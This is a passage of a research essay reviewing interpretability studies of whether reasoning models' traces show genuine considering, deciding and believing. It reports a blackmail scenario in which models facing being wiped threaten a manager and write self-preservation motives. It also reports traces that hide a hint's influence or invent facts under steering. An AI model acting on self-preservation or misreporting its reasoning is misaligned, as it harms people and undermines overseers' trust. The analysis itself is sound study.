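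An "aha" can therefore mark an internal change. Whether such changes are insights is a question about how often they lead to better answers, and d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, tried to find out with over a million traces. They trained three small models by reinforcement learning, saved versions along the way, and had GPT-4o judge whether each trace abandoned one approach for another. These are their results on MATH-500, pooled over the saved versions:

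| Model | Traces that changed approach | Correct if they did | Correct if they didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.65% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.50% | 28.2% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 5.04% | 28.2% | 45.7% |

D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro call changing approach "generally harmful", but, as with "wait", hard problems alone could make traces that change approach less accurate. Comparing traces on the same problem shrank the accuracy gap for the smallest model from 18 percentage points to about 8. Even that comparison can't separate the effect of changing approach from the effect of having already gone wrong. On cryptic crosswords, traces that changed approach were right about twice as often as the others (20.1 against 9.6 per cent), but the difference was no longer statistically significant in the same-problem comparison.

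The study better supports a narrower claim, that sudden insight can't explain much of these models' improvement with training, because changes of approach stayed rare and did not become more helpful. Larger reasoning models may be different.

In a further experiment, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro had the smallest model try each problem again with an instruction to reconsider and think step by step. Accuracy on mathematics rose from 32.2 to 40.6 per cent. The second attempt corrected 50,574 wrong answers and made 23,500 right ones wrong. Every cue they tried told the model to reconsider, so a neutral sentence that prompted it to write more might have worked just as well.

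### Replacing one sentence

None of this measures what a particular sentence in a trace contributes. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured this by applying the substitution test to whole sentences. They used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and ten difficult mathematics problems that it solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time. For each problem they took one trace with a right answer and one with a wrong answer. The traces averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence, they had the model continue 100 times from the text before it and kept only the continuations that replaced the sentence with one of a different meaning. They then compared the final answers with those the model reached when the original sentence stayed in.

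They measured the difference between the two sets of answers with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D = \sum_a p'(a) \ln \frac{p'(a)}{p(a)}$$

Here $p(a)$ is the share of runs that end in answer $a$ with the original sentence, and $p'(a)$ is the share with a different one. Suppose the travel chatbot recommends the train in 80 per cent of runs after it writes "The user has two heavy bags", and in 50 per cent when it writes a different sentence. The divergence is 0.22, whereas it would be zero if the sentence made no difference to the answer.

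Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had more effect than those that recalled facts or carried out calculations. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits, while each of the other four 6s needs four. The model first counted four binary digits for every 6, which gave 20. At sentence 13 it began to convert the number to decimal instead, and the share of continuations that ended correctly rose sharply. It later reached 19, noted the conflict with 20, rechecked its arithmetic and explained where the extra digit had come from.

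The trace in this example looks a lot like considering. It contains two conflicting candidate answers, and how the model resolved the conflict determined the result. Bogdan and colleagues also blocked attention to single sentences and measured how the predictions for later sentences changed. Blocking the sentence where the model decided to recheck 20 had an especially large effect on the sentence that noted the conflict and the one that explained it. So the later text depended on the earlier text roughly as a reader would expect.

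They describe their work as preliminary. The main results come from 20 traces by one model, though an appendix applies the methods to other reasoning models. They also chose problems that the model sometimes solved and sometimes failed. On a problem that the model always solves, no sentence could have much effect on the answer, however sensible the trace looked. Still, the meaning of a sentence did affect the results here, which counts against extending the maze results to every trace. Kambhampati and colleagues can accept this finding, since they cite the study as an example of the research they exempt. The finding is harder to reconcile with their advice to stop looking for meaning in traces that readers could use.

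### Stated reasons

A sentence can also give a reason for an action, and Macar and colleagues tested whether such reasons affect what the model does. In their fictional scenario, a model works as an email assistant called Alex. It learns from the emails that a manager will wipe Alex at five o'clock and is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose him, and their traces contain sentences that seem to state a motive, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations."

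The researchers took 20 blackmail traces from each of four reasoning models and generated 100 continuations for each sentence. A model may express a deleted idea again a few lines later, so the researchers resampled until the idea no longer appeared in the trace. Statements about self-preservation needed only about one to four rounds, the fewest of any category. Removing them hardly changed the outcome, with a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. For a choice between two outcomes, a divergence of 0.002 would correspond to a shift from 50 to about 53 per cent. Sentences in which the model planned the threat had more effect.

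So the sentence about survival did not lead to the blackmail. Something like self-preservation could still have been involved, because the activations could represent the threat of being wiped whether or not the trace mentions it, and Macar and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't rule this out. But quoting the sentence is not enough to show that self-preservation was the model's reason for the blackmail.

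### Steps that leave the answer unchanged

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, call a step decorative if it has almost no effect on the answer. They test a step by slightly changing the numbers in it, making the model answer at once, and recording how its confidence in its original final answer changes. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too, because a step may seem unnecessary only when the earlier text already contains the same information. The score averages the sizes of the two changes:

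$$\text{TTS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|\Delta_{\text{intact}}| + |\Delta_{\text{altered}}|\right)$$

Suppose changing a step lowers the model's confidence from 0.90 to 0.88 when the earlier text is intact, and from 0.40 to 0.10 when it isn't. The step scores 0.16, the average of the two drops, although the first test alone would make it look almost useless.

They tested eleven models, the largest with 1.1 trillion parameters, and counted a step as decorative if it scored 0.005 or less, which means an average change of half a percentage point. On a set of competition mathematics problems, nearly 60 per cent of steps from Qwen3.6-35B were decorative by this standard, about 35 per cent from Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30 per cent from Nemotron3-Super-120B. With the last of these models, they could delete the lowest-scoring half of the steps and keep most of the accuracy, whereas deleting the highest-scoring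 steps quickly ruined it. Training a smaller model on traces shortened in this way reduced its average trace from 732 to 488 tokens with no loss of accuracy on those problems. (The paper calls this a reduction of 66 per cent, but it is a reduction *to* about two thirds.)

The exact percentages are somewhat doubtful, because the score relies on two techniques that the resampling studies criticise. The first, forcing an immediate answer, undervalues plans. In the binary example, it would miss the importance of sentence 13, since the model hadn't yet done the conversion that the sentence led to. The second is editing numbers. If a model notices that a number is wrong and ignores it, its answer stays the same and the step gets a low score, even if the model would have used the original number. Most of the low-scoring steps were calculations, so this could affect the percentages a good deal. But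 the deletion experiment doesn't depend on edited numbers in the same way, and it suggests that many steps are dispensable.

More surprisingly, a model sometimes ignores the self-checks it writes. Zhao and colleagues altered the numbers in the first part of a trace but left a later, correct check unchanged. In some cases the model still gave the wrong answer that followed from the altered numbers. They then steered the activations at the check in a direction that separates high-scoring steps from low-scoring ones. At best, this made the model give the right answer in about half of those cases. The text of the check was the same with and without steering, so the text alone doesn't show whether the model will use it.

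### What the trace leaves out

Even a trace that affects the answer may leave out other things that affect it. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They selected 40 questions on which the hint made the model at least ten percentage points more likely to choose that answer. For each question, they selected a trace that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

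Macar and colleagues then copied the beginning of each trace into a prompt that had no hint and let the model continue 100 times. If the model had taken its answer straight from the hint, without relying on the trace, removing the hint should have removed its effect. But the more of the trace they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually without a sudden jump at any one sentence. With a hint, the model also wrote "Wait" 30 per cent less often. They conclude that the hint had nudged the reasoning by affecting which facts the model brought up and whether it went back over them.

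They found a similar pattern when Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job candidates. The CVs were identical except for names that suggested a Black woman or a White man. In a statistical model, the kinds of sentence that appeared in the traces, such as those calling the candidate overqualified, accounted for an average of 77.5 per cent of the difference in decisions. A manager who read one trace would see considerations that influenced the decision, but she could not tell from it that another name would have brought up different ones.

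### "I worked it out by"

The best-known case of a model explaining an answer it gave without written steps is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 and traced which internal features contributed to the answer. One group of features approximated the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from 6 and 9. Together they produced 95. When the model was asked how it had done the sum, its explanation was the method taught in schools, in which you add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

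The model had added the numbers, so "I worked it out" was true in a weak sense, but its account of the method was false. Explanations of carrying are common in human writing, and a model can learn to reproduce them without learning to observe how it adds. People make the same kind of mistake. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who tended to choose the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings and then cited the quality of the material as their reason. The shoppers had still made a choice, even though they explained it wrongly. Similarly, a model's false explanation doesn't show that it compared nothing.

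If the model had first written out the carrying, it could have described the method accurately by reading its own text. To test whether a model can report on its activations, researchers need to put something in them that isn't in the text. Lindsey introduced a test of this kind, called concept injection, in 2025. He told a model that researchers might inject "thoughts" into its activations, added a vector representing a concept in some trials but not others, and asked whether it noticed anything.

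*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models sometimes noticed the injection and named the concept. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 identified an injected vector for text in capital letters. It reported an injected thought immediately, before writing any words about shouting from which it could have inferred the concept. It also described the thought as overly intense, which the paper treats as a possible embellishment suggested by the prompt.

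According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected injections about 20 per cent of the time, with almost no false alarms. A report of an injection is therefore strong evidence that there was one, but the lack of a report is very weak evidence that there wasn't. If half the trials contain an injection, a trial with no report still has a 44 per cent chance of containing one.

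The same paper describes two later replications of the effect in open models, one by Vogel in 2025 in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and one by Lederman and Mahowald in 2026. Lederman and Mahowald found that models could often tell that something was unusual but then named the wrong concept, so noticing and naming seem to be separate abilities. They also examined whether a steered model only infers an anomaly because the steering makes the text in front of it look improbable, without direct access to the activation. Prompts also affected detection in *Latent Introspection*, where a document about introspection improved Qwen-32B's detection of injections but a similar document reduced Llama-70B's accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent.

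These results show that what a model writes about its internal states can depend on those states, but they are far from supporting a statement like "I considered both options". The experiments tested single concepts that researchers had inserted into the models, and the models failed to detect most of them. No model was asked how it had compared two things. The closest question was how it had added two numbers, and the model's answer was wrong.

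### Where the word fits

"Considered" is easiest to defend when a problem is difficult and the model hasn't settled on an answer before it starts to write. In the binary example, the trace represented both answers, and replacing a sentence could change which one the model gave. The evidence that the model compared them is weaker, because it comes from a close study of one trace. On easy problems, a model may have settled on its answer before the trace begins, in which case even a comparison that looks careful would not be considering. In the blackmail experiment, there is some support for "it considered how to threaten him", because the plans affected the outcome, but very little for "it threatened him in order to survive".

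For the travel chatbot, a researcher could go back to the sentence that gives the coach fare, let the model continue many times with and without it, and count the recommendations. If they shifted towards the coach only when the fare was low, the written comparison would be influencing the recommendation, as it appears to. If the chatbot recommended the train every time, whatever it had written about the coach, the comparison would have no effect. Either result would be better evidence of whether the chatbot considered the coach than its own answer to that question.

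## "Deciding": when the choice is fixed

Suppose the travel chatbot writes a page about fares and luggage, recommends the train, and the user later says it decided on the train. If she is right, there was a point after which the coach was no longer an option. That point might have come in the last line of the page, in a sentence in the middle, or before the chatbot had written anything, in which case the chatbot used the page only to defend a choice it had already made.

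Bratman (1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans, which people fill in as they go. Someone who decides on Monday to take Friday's train has settled how she will travel, and she moves on to questions that depend on it, such as when to leave the house. She also resists reconsidering. Thinking takes time, and other people may have made plans that depend on hers, so she doesn't reopen the question whenever somebody mentions coaches, though she should if the train is cancelled. Somebody who will probably take the train but is still comparing fares is leaning towards it but hasn't decided.

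Bratman's account is about deciding *to* do something. People also decide *that* something is so, as a jury does when it decides that a witness lied. Most experiments on language models concern answers to questions, which are more like verdicts than plans. But both kinds of decision settle a question and guide what comes next.

### The draw, the internal state and the end of the trace

The random draw between "second" and "first" settled which option the reply recommended. But a random number doesn't depend on fares or journey times, so it is odd to call the draw a decision. If the model had given "second" a probability of 0.999, the draw would have had almost no influence on the recommendation.

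People often announce a choice long after they have made it. Similarly, a model's activations might contain a state that settles the recommendation before the end of the trace and shapes the text in between. A reader would naturally place the decision at the end of the trace, because the answer comes next, but an earlier state of this kind would fit Bratman's account better than a draw or a position in the text does.

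One way to look for the point where the choice is fixed is to measure how predictable the outcome is at each position in the text. Let $p_t$ be the probability that the chatbot ends up recommending the train, given the text up to position $t$. A researcher can estimate $p_t$ by sampling many continuations from that position and taking the fraction that recommend the train. It might be 0.7 before the trace begins, 0.95 after a sentence about heavy bags and 0.999 by the last line.

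The value before the trace, $p_0$, limits what anyone could read from the model at that stage. The activations there are the same in every run of the same question, apart from rounding, so no reading of them can predict how a single run will end with an accuracy above

$$\max(p_0,\ 1-p_0)$$

If $p_0$ is 0.7, the limit is 70 per cent. The choice in those runs can't have been fixed before the trace, because the draws made during the trace still affected it.

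A $p_0$ close to 1 is necessary for an early decision but doesn't prove that there was one. The answer to 37 × 24 is predictable before anyone does the multiplication, and with greedy decoding every outcome is predictable from the start. To show that the model has decided, a researcher also has to find a state that represents the choice and affects what follows.

### Reading a choice before the trace

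Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, looked for such a state in models choosing whether to call a tool or reply without one. They gave two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, requests and descriptions of available tools, such as a weather service. They saved the activations just before the first token of the trace and trained a linear probe on them to predict whether the model would call a tool.

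They scored the probe by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case in which the model called a tool than to one in which it didn't:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{tool}} > s_{\text{no tool}})$$

Suppose three tool cases score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two other cases score 0.5 and 0.2. Pairing each tool case with each of the other two gives six pairs. The tool case has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

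The AUROC before the trace was above 0.90 in all four combinations of two models and two sets of requests, and above 0.95 in three of them. It dropped noticeably about 5 per cent of the way into the trace, then rose to nearly 1 by the end. The probe's early prediction matched its prediction at the end of the trace more than 80 per cent of the time.

The dip could mean that the model reopens the question during the trace, or the choice may still have been present, only not at the token where Esakkiraja and colleagues looked. In *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026), probes that read a single position did little better than chance at predicting a model's answer from points within long traces, while probes that combined information from many positions succeeded.

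Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, did a similar experiment with answers to yes-or-no questions. They used five instruction-tuned models with between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters, none of them a reasoning model. The models had to spot anachronisms, judge whether an action is socially acceptable, judge whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and solve short logic puzzles about the order of things. These are the ranges across the five models:

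| Task | AUROC before the reasoning |
|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 |
| Social acceptability | 0.993–0.998 |
| Sport | 0.808–0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 |

Cox and colleagues say the scores on logical deduction are low because the models work out those answers while they write. Written reasoning did help most on that task overall. The answer was also much harder to read beforehand in the reasoning model GPT-OSS 20B than in the five smaller models, except on anachronisms, where the score was again above 0.9.

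### What else the probe might be reading

A probe can predict a model's choice without detecting a choice the model has already made. Some of the requests that Esakkiraja and colleagues used came with an empty list of tools, and a model with no tools will hardly ever call one. A probe that had only learned to detect an empty list would get those cases right. Their other set mixed requests that the available tools could handle with requests that they couldn't, so a probe could do well there by detecting the mismatch. A model has to represent such facts before it can choose sensibly, but it can represent them before it has chosen.

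Cox and colleagues accept something close to this. They found that the words their anachronism direction made more likely included general terms such as "impossible". They conclude that their probes detect concepts like implausibility, and they argue that such a concept can reasonably be called a "pre-committed answer" when it is enough for an observer to infer what the model will say. That seems too generous, because an observer who knows that the train is twice as fast can often infer what a traveller will choose before she has chosen.

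Their explanation of the logic puzzles also fits the individual models badly. If a low score meant that a model worked out its answers in writing, the models that gain most from writing should have the lowest scores. But Gemma 2 9B gained the most, going from 65.4 to 89.6 per cent correct, and had the highest score, 0.878. Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the lowest, 0.688. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but this pattern is what we would expect if the probes were picking up features of the puzzles, because a better model's answers depend more reliably on those features.

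For comparison, the researchers could train a second classifier on the questions alone, without the model's activations, and count only the probe's improvement over it. They could also test the probe on closely matched requests that differ in what the model does but not in whether a suitable tool is available.

### Pushing the choice the other way

Both groups also steered their models. Esakkiraja and colleagues pushed towards or away from a tool call, using the difference between the average activations in the two kinds of case. At the strongest settings, these are the percentages of 100 test requests on which the model's action flipped:

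| Model and test set | From tool to no tool | From no tool to tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A vector from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped nothing, so the effect doesn't come from disturbance alone.

The traces often justified the new choice. In one example, a user says "play baby Shark" and the only tool sets the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explains that it can't play songs. Under steering, it writes that the user may want to hear the song, concludes that the correct action is to set the volume to 100, and does so. Esakkiraja and colleagues had two other language models classify the traces. For When2Call, the two gave the same classification in 58 of the cases where steering had made Qwen3-4B call a tool. In 53 of these, the trace contained invented facts,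 settings or user wishes that supported the call. In the other five, it mentioned an obstacle and then dismissed it on weak grounds. When steering stopped a tool call, the trace more often became long and hesitant.

The researchers added the vector while the model read the prompt and throughout everything it wrote. Doing so may change what the model chooses, but it doesn't show when the model chooses, so the experiment can't establish that the choice came first and the model then made up reasons for it.

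The same problem is worse in the experiments by Cox and colleagues, who added their vector only at positions after the prompt and so left unchanged the state from which they had read the answer. Their steering flipped answers more often than random vectors of the same size did. Sometimes the model supported the new answer with a falsehood, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases it stated the right facts and then contradicted them. Cox and colleagues take the well-constructed falsehoods as a sign that the model's reasoning was still intact. Yet in 108 of a random sample of 200 flipped answers, their automatic judge found both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow, which looks more like breakdown than rationalisation.

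Cox and colleagues acknowledge that their steering may have acted directly on the tokens of the final answer, and suggest stopping it before the model writes them. That would rule out a direct effect on the answer, but to test whether the model had decided before writing the trace, researchers would need to steer only before the trace begins. This is feasible, since the *Latent Introspection* researchers steered Qwen-32B during the first turn of a conversation and still found an effect after they had stopped.

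If the final choice flipped under those conditions, the early state would have influenced it. The researchers could then paste the original, unsteered trace after the altered prompt to test whether that influence passed through the activations or depended on what the model wrote. The choice would still flip in the first case and flip back in the second. They should also ask the altered model whether `set_volume` can play songs. If it now answers yes, the vector has changed what the model treats as true about the tool, and the call may follow sensibly from that.

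In GPT-OSS 20B, steering changed the answers hardly more than random vectors did, even on anachronisms, where the probe predicted the answer well. So steering along a direction may not change an answer even when a probe can read the answer from that direction. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models rely more on what they write. Esakkiraja and colleagues could read tool choices early in the same model, but they didn't try to steer it because its architecture would have needed a different technique. Both findings may be right, because deciding whether a tool fits a request usually takes less reasoning than solving a logic puzzle.

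### Answers that settle partway

Nearly all of these models are small. The main evidence from large ones comes from Boppana and colleagues, who studied DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS 120B on multiple-choice questions. On MMLU-Redux, a test mostly of general knowledge, their probes could often identify the final answer from the start of the trace. In 215 of 522 traces from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence in one option was at least 90 per cent throughout. In one of these traces, about the phrase "New World Order", the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's reading did not change.

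These results are harder to explain by features of the question. Nothing about the form of a history question makes B the right letter, so a probe that reads "B" from the activations is probably using information the model computed in identifying the answer. This does not yet show that the model had settled on that answer.

On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probes' accuracy started near chance and improved gradually over the trace. On the easier test, a probe could read the answer at the outset in the full DeepSeek-R1, but in a smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to imitate it, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. Experiments on small models may therefore underestimate how early a large model's answer to an easy question is fixed.

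For problems that do need a trace, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the point where the answer becomes fixed, which they call the commitment boundary. Like Hwang and colleagues, they made the model answer from incomplete traces, in this case after every sentence. In GPT-OSS 20B on competition mathematics, the largest jump in confidence was typically 4.6 times as big as the next largest, so a single sentence usually fixed the answer. The boundary came after 13 to 23 per cent of the trace in a Gemma model and 43 to 68 per cent in GPT-OSS 20B, depending on the test.

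They had excluded every problem that the model could solve without a trace, so their results don't cover choices made before the trace began. In the remaining traces, some models first gave a different answer with high confidence and then dropped it. Traces with such intermediate guesses were more than twice as long as the others. This looks much like changing one's mind before deciding. But Scalena and colleagues point out that making a model answer is itself an intervention. A person who has to name a train or a coach on the spot will name one even if she hasn't decided.

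Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, avoid having the model write an early answer. They gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct simple arithmetic questions, such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, and told it to put its verdict on the last of five lines. At each token before the verdict they computed how much more likely the model was to continue with "yes" than with "no":

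$$\delta_t = \ln P(\text{yes} \mid \text{text up to } t) - \ln P(\text{no} \mid \text{text up to } t)$$

If the probabilities are 0.45 and 0.05, $\delta_t$ is 2.2, and "yes" has 90 per cent of the total for the two answers. Zhang and colleagues count the model as committed once $\delta_t$ favours its eventual answer by at least 2 and the preference never reverses before the verdict. On average, the model committed 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict, which came after roughly 37 to 54 tokens. The measure could also settle on a wrong answer when the model was going to give one, so it tracks the answer the model will give, whether or not that answer is correct.

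The definition makes some lead inevitable. Every football match with a winner has a last moment when the winning side went ahead, but nobody knew then that it would stay ahead. Zhang and colleagues likewise can identify the moment of commitment only by looking back from the verdict. The length of the lead is still informative, and it was shorter in a stricter version of the test. They avoid calling the measure a belief or a decision, and when they steered the model, $\delta_t$ shifted a little but the answers didn't reliably change.

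The answer a model seems to have settled on early can differ from the one it gives. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away to wash the car. The model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs, though the car has to be there to be washed. Jo then used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, to read the activations just before the recommendation. In five of six runs where the model went on to say "drive", the oracle's reading was "walk".

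Jo suggests that walking is the model's default and that long reasoning sometimes overrides it late on. That is possible, but the oracle read "walk" in only 10 of the 16 runs that ended in "walk". It predicted the recommendation no better than always guessing "walk" would have, and it may have been responding to something common to runs with either recommendation. Jo calls these results preliminary.

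### Whether an early answer holds

On Bratman's account, an intention should survive some pressure, so it matters whether an early answer does too. Cox and colleagues took questions their models had answered correctly and replaced the written reasoning with either an ellipsis or an altered version that implied the opposite answer. The table shows how often the final answer changed.

| Task | Reasoning removed | Misleading reasoning |
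|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social acceptability | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sport | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0–20% | 18–40% |

They take the small effect of removing the reasoning as evidence that the answer usually came before the reasoning. But a model that doesn't need its written reasoning may still compute the answer only when it has to give it. The results on logical deduction suggest this, because two of the models kept all their answers without the reasoning, even though the probes could read those answers only poorly beforehand.

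The misleading reasoning is a better test. On anachronisms the probes ranked the answers almost perfectly, and yet each of the five models abandoned more than half of its right answers when the text argued for the wrong one. On social questions the answers were just as readable but mostly survived. So two answers that look equally settled to a probe can differ greatly in how firmly the model holds them. (A person ought to reconsider when she meets a good argument, so giving way isn't always a sign that nothing was settled. Here, though, the argument contained mistakes that the model could have rejected.)

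Scalena and colleagues tried something similar by altering some of the numbers in traces from GPT-OSS 20B. When they changed a fifth of the numbers after the commitment boundary, the model kept its answer in 95 per cent of runs, and when they changed half, it did so in 72 per cent. When they made the same changes before the boundary and cut off everything after it, the figures were 61 and 27 per cent. The comparison isn't quite even, because a model given corrupted text after the boundary can still use the intact calculation before it. But the answer seems to withstand moderate interference once it has settled. "Commitment" here is a matter of degree, since corrupting half of the later numbers still changed more than a quarter of the answers.

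### A rhyme chosen in advance

The clearest example of an internal state that works like a plan comes from poetry. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its activations included features for possible rhymes, among them "rabbit", and it then wrote a line ending in that word. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". When they added a "green" feature, it wrote a line that led up to "green", although that doesn't rhyme.

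The rhyme experiment avoids much of the problem with steering answers. Steering a model towards "yes" might affect only the word "yes", but changing the planned rhyme word, which comes last, also changed the words before it. The model was fitting the line to an ending it hadn't yet written. In Bratman's terms, it had a partial plan and filled in the rest.

The plan only had to last for one line, and it was less settled than a person's intention usually is, since "habit" was active as an alternative alongside "rabbit". Choosing a rhyme also doesn't involve weighing anything like fares against journey times. But "it had decided to end on 'rabbit'" describes a state that researchers found before the line began, and changing that state changed both the last word and the words leading up to it. No experiment on answers or tool calls has yet provided as much evidence for "it decided on the train".

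## "Believing": whether one state lies behind many answers

Suppose someone asks the travel chatbot how likely the 9.15 train is to be late, and it replies "about 30 per cent". We can report this without mental words by saying that the chatbot output "about 30 per cent". Someone who says that the chatbot *believes* a delay is 30 per cent likely is also predicting its other replies. If the chatbot does believe this, it should call a delay unlikely, refuse a bet at even odds that the train will be late, and perhaps still tell a user with a flight to catch to travel earlier. If the operator then announces engineering works, all these replies should change together.

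A belief in this sense is one state that shows in many different responses, guides action and changes with evidence. A chatbot could answer each question sensibly without such a state, if each kind of question triggered a separate habit. The two possibilities lead to different predictions about how its answers fit together.

### One number behind sixteen answers

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model reads a patient's profile, and the unknown is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads a transcript of Werewolf, a game in which players try to find the secret werewolves among them, and the unknown is whether a particular player is a werewolf. In the third, it reads about a social science experiment and has to predict which of two groups had the higher average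 result.

Each case came with 16 prompts. One asked for a probability, two asked the model to pick one of five levels of likelihood, and 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Twelve of the decisions used three wordings. The prompt either told the model to act above a certain probability, or said how much worse a missed case was than a false alarm, or offered a bet. If a missed case is $r$ times as bad as a false alarm, or the bet wins $r$ points and loses one, the model should act when the probability is at least

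$$t = \frac{1}{r+1}$$

so a ratio of 4 corresponds to a threshold of 20 per cent.

Smolin and Wilder then assumed that each case has one hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. The chance of a "yes" depends on it as follows:

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{yes} \mid z) = \alpha + \beta\,\text{logit}(z), \qquad \text{logit}(z) = \ln\frac{z}{1-z}$$

Each prompt has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and $\beta$ must be positive so that a higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely. Suppose $\alpha$ is 2.77 and $\beta$ is 2 for the screening prompt. For a patient with $z = 0.4$, logit$(z)$ is −0.41 and the right-hand side is 1.96, which gives an 88 per cent chance that the model recommends screening. The chance is 16 per cent with $z = 0.1$ and 50 per cent with $z = 0.2$, so the model is more likely than not to recommend screening when $z$ is above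 0.2. The formula's simplicity matters because, if the answers could depend on $z$ in any way, one number could encode any pattern of answers.

They estimated these constants from some of the cases. For each new case, they inferred $z$ from the model's three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred $z$ from the decisions and used it to predict the answers about likelihood. They scored the predictions by concordance, which extends AUROC to answers with more than two values. As with AUROC, guessing gives 0.5.

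Concordance was about 0.8 to 0.95 for the strongest models and much lower for the weaker ones, broadly following the models' general ability. Allowing two hidden numbers per case, or a more flexible curve, hardly changed the predictions.

The predictions also carried over to new material. Smolin and Wilder fitted a version of the formula that compares $z$ with the threshold implied by the prompt:

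$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{yes} \mid z) = \alpha + \beta\,[\text{logit}(z) - \text{logit}(t)]$$

The rule uses the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for every wording. It was fitted to two wordings and tested on the third, then fitted to two domains and tested on the third, and finally tested with both the wording and the domain changed. For the most capable models, the AUROC stayed close to 1, while weaker models became noticeably harder to predict. If each kind of prompt triggered a separate habit, it would be surprising that a rule fitted to decisions about patients and experiments could predict bets about werewolves.

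But $z$ might measure something cruder than belief, such as how alarming a patient's profile is, given their age and blood pressure. A model that responded to this would also have one number behind its answers. The success across domains makes this explanation less likely, since the signs of kidney disease are very different from the signs of a werewolf. But $z$ could still be a general impression of how strongly the text points towards "yes". To distinguish this from belief, researchers could add evidence that changes the probability but leaves most of the profile as alarming as before, such as a normal result from an accurate kidney test. The study doesn't test how $z$ responds to new evidence, because every case is a single decision on fixed information.

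### The same choice in different words

The constants also show where each model switches from "no" to "yes". A model that followed its instructions perfectly would switch at the same probability in all three wordings. Weaker models didn't, and often needed a higher probability to act when the prompt described the choice as a bet. In the strongest models these framing effects largely disappeared. (Caution about bets isn't necessarily irrational, since people who dislike risk behave the same way.)

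A weak model may give an event a 60 per cent probability but turn down a bet on it that pays two to one. These answers seem to contradict each other, and a single case is hard to interpret. Over many cases, though, the model may accept the bet more often as its stated probability rises. Its answers would then depend on a common state, and the fault would lie in how it turns that state into bets. Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models can have degrees of belief in this sense that do not take the form of probabilities.

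Asking the best models directly for a probability works well. Their answer to that single question had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all their other answers combined, measured as concordance above chance.

### What the instance has already written

If the chatbot has a belief about the 9.15, every new conversation might begin with the same belief, or each instance might form its own as it writes. Smolin and Wilder tested this with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 on 30 cases from each domain. Each model wrote five separate pieces of reasoning about a case. From the end of each piece, it then gave five independent answers to the question about probability, for a total of 750 answers per model in each domain.

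The measure was the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in answers to one case that comes from differences between the pieces of reasoning:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Suppose the averages for the five pieces have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and so do the answers that follow any one piece. The ICC is then 100/(100 + 100), or 0.5. The actual values were typically around 0.5, so about half of the variation in a model's stated probability for a given case depended on which piece of reasoning the instance had already written.

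In a second experiment, the models answered all 16 prompts after each of 20 pieces of reasoning. Answers that followed different pieces of reasoning about the same case predicted one another to some extent, but generally less well than answers that followed the same piece. This suggests an intermediate answer to the question of who or what has the belief, in which instances with the same weights start out with similar beliefs and then diverge through their own reasoning.

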